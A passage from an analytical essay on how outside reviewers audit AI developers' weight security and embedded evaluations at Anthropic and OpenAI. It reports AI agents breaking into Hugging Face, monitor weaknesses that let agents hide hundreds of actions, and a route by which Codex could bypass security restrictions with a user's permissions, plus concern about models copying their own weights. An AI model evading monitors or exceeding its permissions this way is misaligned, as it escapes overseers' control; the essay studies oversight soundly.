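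AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs across the company's systems, checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections, several audit teams independent of one another, and rewards for staff who report a theft. These measures are meant to force anyone hiding a copy of the weights to defeat several of them at once. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026. But a developer could already begin one part of it by giving an outside party daily hashes of its weight-access log. An auditor who arrived in 2028 could then check the log back to the first hash.

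### What Anthropic has promised

Over the past year and a half, Anthropic has shifted its published commitments from outside tests of its security controls towards outside reviews of its risk reports. The sampling audit that Anthropic expected in May 2025, described earlier, would have been roughly an AAL-2 audit of weight access. But sophisticated insiders were outside the scope of the ASL-3 standard, so a clean result would not have shown that the weights were protected from them.

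Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic says that since April, under version 3.2, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of these reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. The trust elects some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Its approval power reduces managers' control over who reviews the reports, though random assignment, as in Gujarat, would remove that control entirely. Anthropic's public summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3, the last of which took effect on May 26, do not mention a sampling audit of access controls.

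Someone who reviews a Risk Report judges whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions, and can do that thoroughly without opening an access log. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the company supplied non-public evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to indicate wherever this evidence had influenced its conclusions, so that readers could see where it relied on what the company had told it. If one of those documents had described two-party approval of weight access, METR would have learned the rule but not how often staff followed it.

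Anthropic's revised policy on reporting breaches of its commitments, published in March 2026, lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. An auditor could ask how many of these inquiries concerned access to the weights and what became of them. The auditor would learn little from a count of zero, because employees may not know of a breach or may not want to report it.

### Six days at OpenAI

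In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model through an interface and updated its own answers to a risk questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Readers therefore know that OpenAI had a say in the text, but not what METR would have written otherwise.

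OpenAI opened more of its records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings in August. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their review covered only July 7 to 13.

Six days is very little time for reading logs. Hugging Face's own log of the attack held more than 17,000 actions. Three people reading a log of that length for eight hours a day over six days would have about 30 seconds for each entry. The three investigators therefore had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, added on X that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident,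 left out key details, or were very hard to understand.

A reviewer who uses AI in this way can measure part of the risk. Suppose the AI reads 17,000 entries and marks nearly all of them as irrelevant. The reviewer closely reads a random sample of 100 of those and finds no mistakes. By the calculation used earlier for clean samples, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3%, so the AI could still have missed roughly 500 relevant entries. Checking more entries would lower the limit but use up the time the reviewer had hoped to save.

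Mother Jones considered the study incomplete. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, a claim OpenAI contests, but the criticism rests largely on limits the investigators had disclosed. Their report is useful evidence about what they found in the records for one week, but much weaker evidence that nothing else happened, because they had too little time to look everywhere and could not be sure what the AI had missed.

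A similar review of weight access would be easier in one respect, because entries in an access log all have the same few fields. An ordinary program can match them with approvals, and nobody has to interpret an agent's reasoning. But the investigators at OpenAI were studying an attack whose victim had noticed it and kept its own log. If someone copies model weights, there may be no outside record of the theft, and the reviewer would depend much more on the developer.

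#### A second exercise the same summer

From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher, who worked on site with an escort and had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Both researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

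They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, bypass security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using it. If that person was currently approved to read the weights, Codex could presumably have read them too, and the access log would have recorded this under the employee's account. An auditor who saw the log entry and a valid approval would have had no reason to question either.

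OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers, METR and Redwood, could not disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified this, so the claim that the fixes work is also self-reported.

### Reviewers who work inside the companies

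On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's arrangement with METR came first. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

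Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside reviewers. Reviewers in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and gives reviewers access like an employee's.

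OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and each has different access:

| Reviewer | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices | Roughly that of the internal risk-assessment teams |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Lowest tier |
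| Accenture, at Anthropic | Tests of the models, their alignment and their safeguards | Limited so far, as the work is at an early stage |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and the monitoring of models | Saved versions of the model, test results and monitoring records from that run |
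| Transluce, at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

OpenAI described the initial focus of its assessments as alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. None of the four tasks is to check which employees can read the weights or whether anyone approved their access. These descriptions of the assessments come mainly from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement at length.

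The focus on model behaviour is understandable after a summer in which AI agents, not employees, caused the worst known incidents. Some of the work may incidentally involve weight security. If Apollo found that a model had tried to copy its own weights, for instance, someone would have to find out which account it had used. But a favourable report on a model's behaviour would not be evidence about the approvals. Brundage and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which an auditor examines a company's well-protected public product and misses weaker protection around the stored weights.

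METR's team at Anthropic could come closest to checking weight access, because it can report on the company's practices. But its access, which matches a risk-assessment team's, may not include the original access logs, which security staff normally hold. METR would need to see the query that produces the list of accounts with access to the weights, and to read log entries in the system that created them. METR's own staff should appear on that list if they can reach the weights. A query limited to Anthropic employees would leave them out, just as the filtered query in the earlier example left out contractors.

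### Who controls the review

#### Money

METR says it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR is funded by donations and had raised $71 million in six months by August 2026. The companies do give METR access to their models and let it use them for free in tests. Some of its staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. These ties are a reason to want a second reviewer with different ties, but unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR does not depend on fees from the companies it reviews.

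*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledged when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A firm that has planned its spending around one client's programme could find it hard to publish something that might end the relationship.

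Goodfire has a different possible conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work, since Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. It may well help find faults in models, which is the stated aim, but it is poorly suited to reassuring outsiders. Goodfire does also plan to publish some of what it learns.

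#### People and documents

Both companies choose their reviewers. OpenAI also approves individual team members in many cases and can choose which staff the teams speak to, Mother Jones reports. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to the station that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

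OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that this kind of review has no standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. A list of approved contacts can also have an innocent purpose, such as keeping reviewers away from unrelated projects. But a dishonest or embarrassed manager could use the same list to keep them from talking to the one engineer who knows about a gap.

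The missing messages would matter in an audit of weight access because some approvals, like the team leader's in the earlier example, may exist only in a chat. A reviewer who cannot open the messaging system has to accept the company's copy of such a message and cannot look for others.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells a reviewer that an emergency account can open the weight files without a second approval. Under such a rule, the reviewer would need to find the account in the identity system or get OpenAI to confirm that it exists before publishing this. Requiring corroboration is sensible, but the company controls both ways of getting it, because it decides what to confirm and which systems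 the reviewer can open. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse lightly.

#### Publication and secrecy

The companies have two main reasons for controlling what reviewers see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious people and that some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share even this after an internal review if the question is important enough. METR also keeps the evaluation team separate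 from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Companies have strong reasons for secrecy about model weights. A list of who can read the files and which accounts bypass the approval procedure would help a thief. The reviewer has to see that list, but the company should not publish it. A thief would gain almost nothing, however, from learning that a reviewer tested 400 accesses, drawn at random from a list of 5,000, and found three without approval. If a company redacted those figures on security grounds, readers could not judge the result.

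According to NDTV, Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The published terms have improved since the summer, when METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot.

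These rights help readers judge a report, but they don't supply the missing evidence. If Apollo discloses that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, a reader still doesn't know whether the statement was true. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. None of the published terms described here includes such a provision.

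Engineers have built tools that could reduce the conflict between secrecy and access. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google cannot see the test prompts that an outside evaluator uses. An auditor of weight access needs similar protection for the list of sampled log entries. Another system uses specially protected chips to keep each side's data hidden from the other. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tried it, though only on small systems outside production.

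#### Time and staff

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it conceded that the comparison was imperfect. Krell pointed out that those banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had asked for.

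Krell's objection is strongest against a claim to have covered the whole company. Six people could certainly check weight-access approvals well if they did little else for a few weeks, since software can do most of the matching, though they would have to give up some of their work on the models. Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six people, but it has only four months and must answer four other questions.

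### What the law and the White House accord require

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and the company can end or narrow them. Illinois will be an exception under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to MINT Research, from January 1, 2028, the law will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. AVERI, Brundage's institute, endorsed the bill.

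A legal duty prevents a developer from cancelling an awkward audit. But developers will commission the audits, so the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat could appear here too, unless the regulator controls the choice of auditor or has someone recheck the work. A published summary may also be too short to be useful. An auditor could write "The company complied with its access policy" after reading 25 approval forms that the company chose, or after matching every entry in an independent log.

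The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. Its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. If he is right on both points, a company can keep the pledge without showing any outsider its weight-access records.

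Other rules cover some of the same risks. Brundage and colleagues include model theft among the subjects of an audit, under information security, and note that their four risk categories largely match those in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. However, a rule that makes a company responsible for preventing theft does not necessarily entitle an auditor to see the company's logs. An auditor who wants to rely on any of these rules should check whether it covers weight security, whether it lets the auditor demand original records, and whether it penalizes false statements to the auditor.

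If the terms of the 2019 order against Facebook, described earlier, applied to weight access, an auditor could reject a spreadsheet of accounts and insist on watching the query run. The order also barred the company from misleading its assessor, so an administrator who edited the list before the auditor saw it would expose the company to legal action as well as a bad report.
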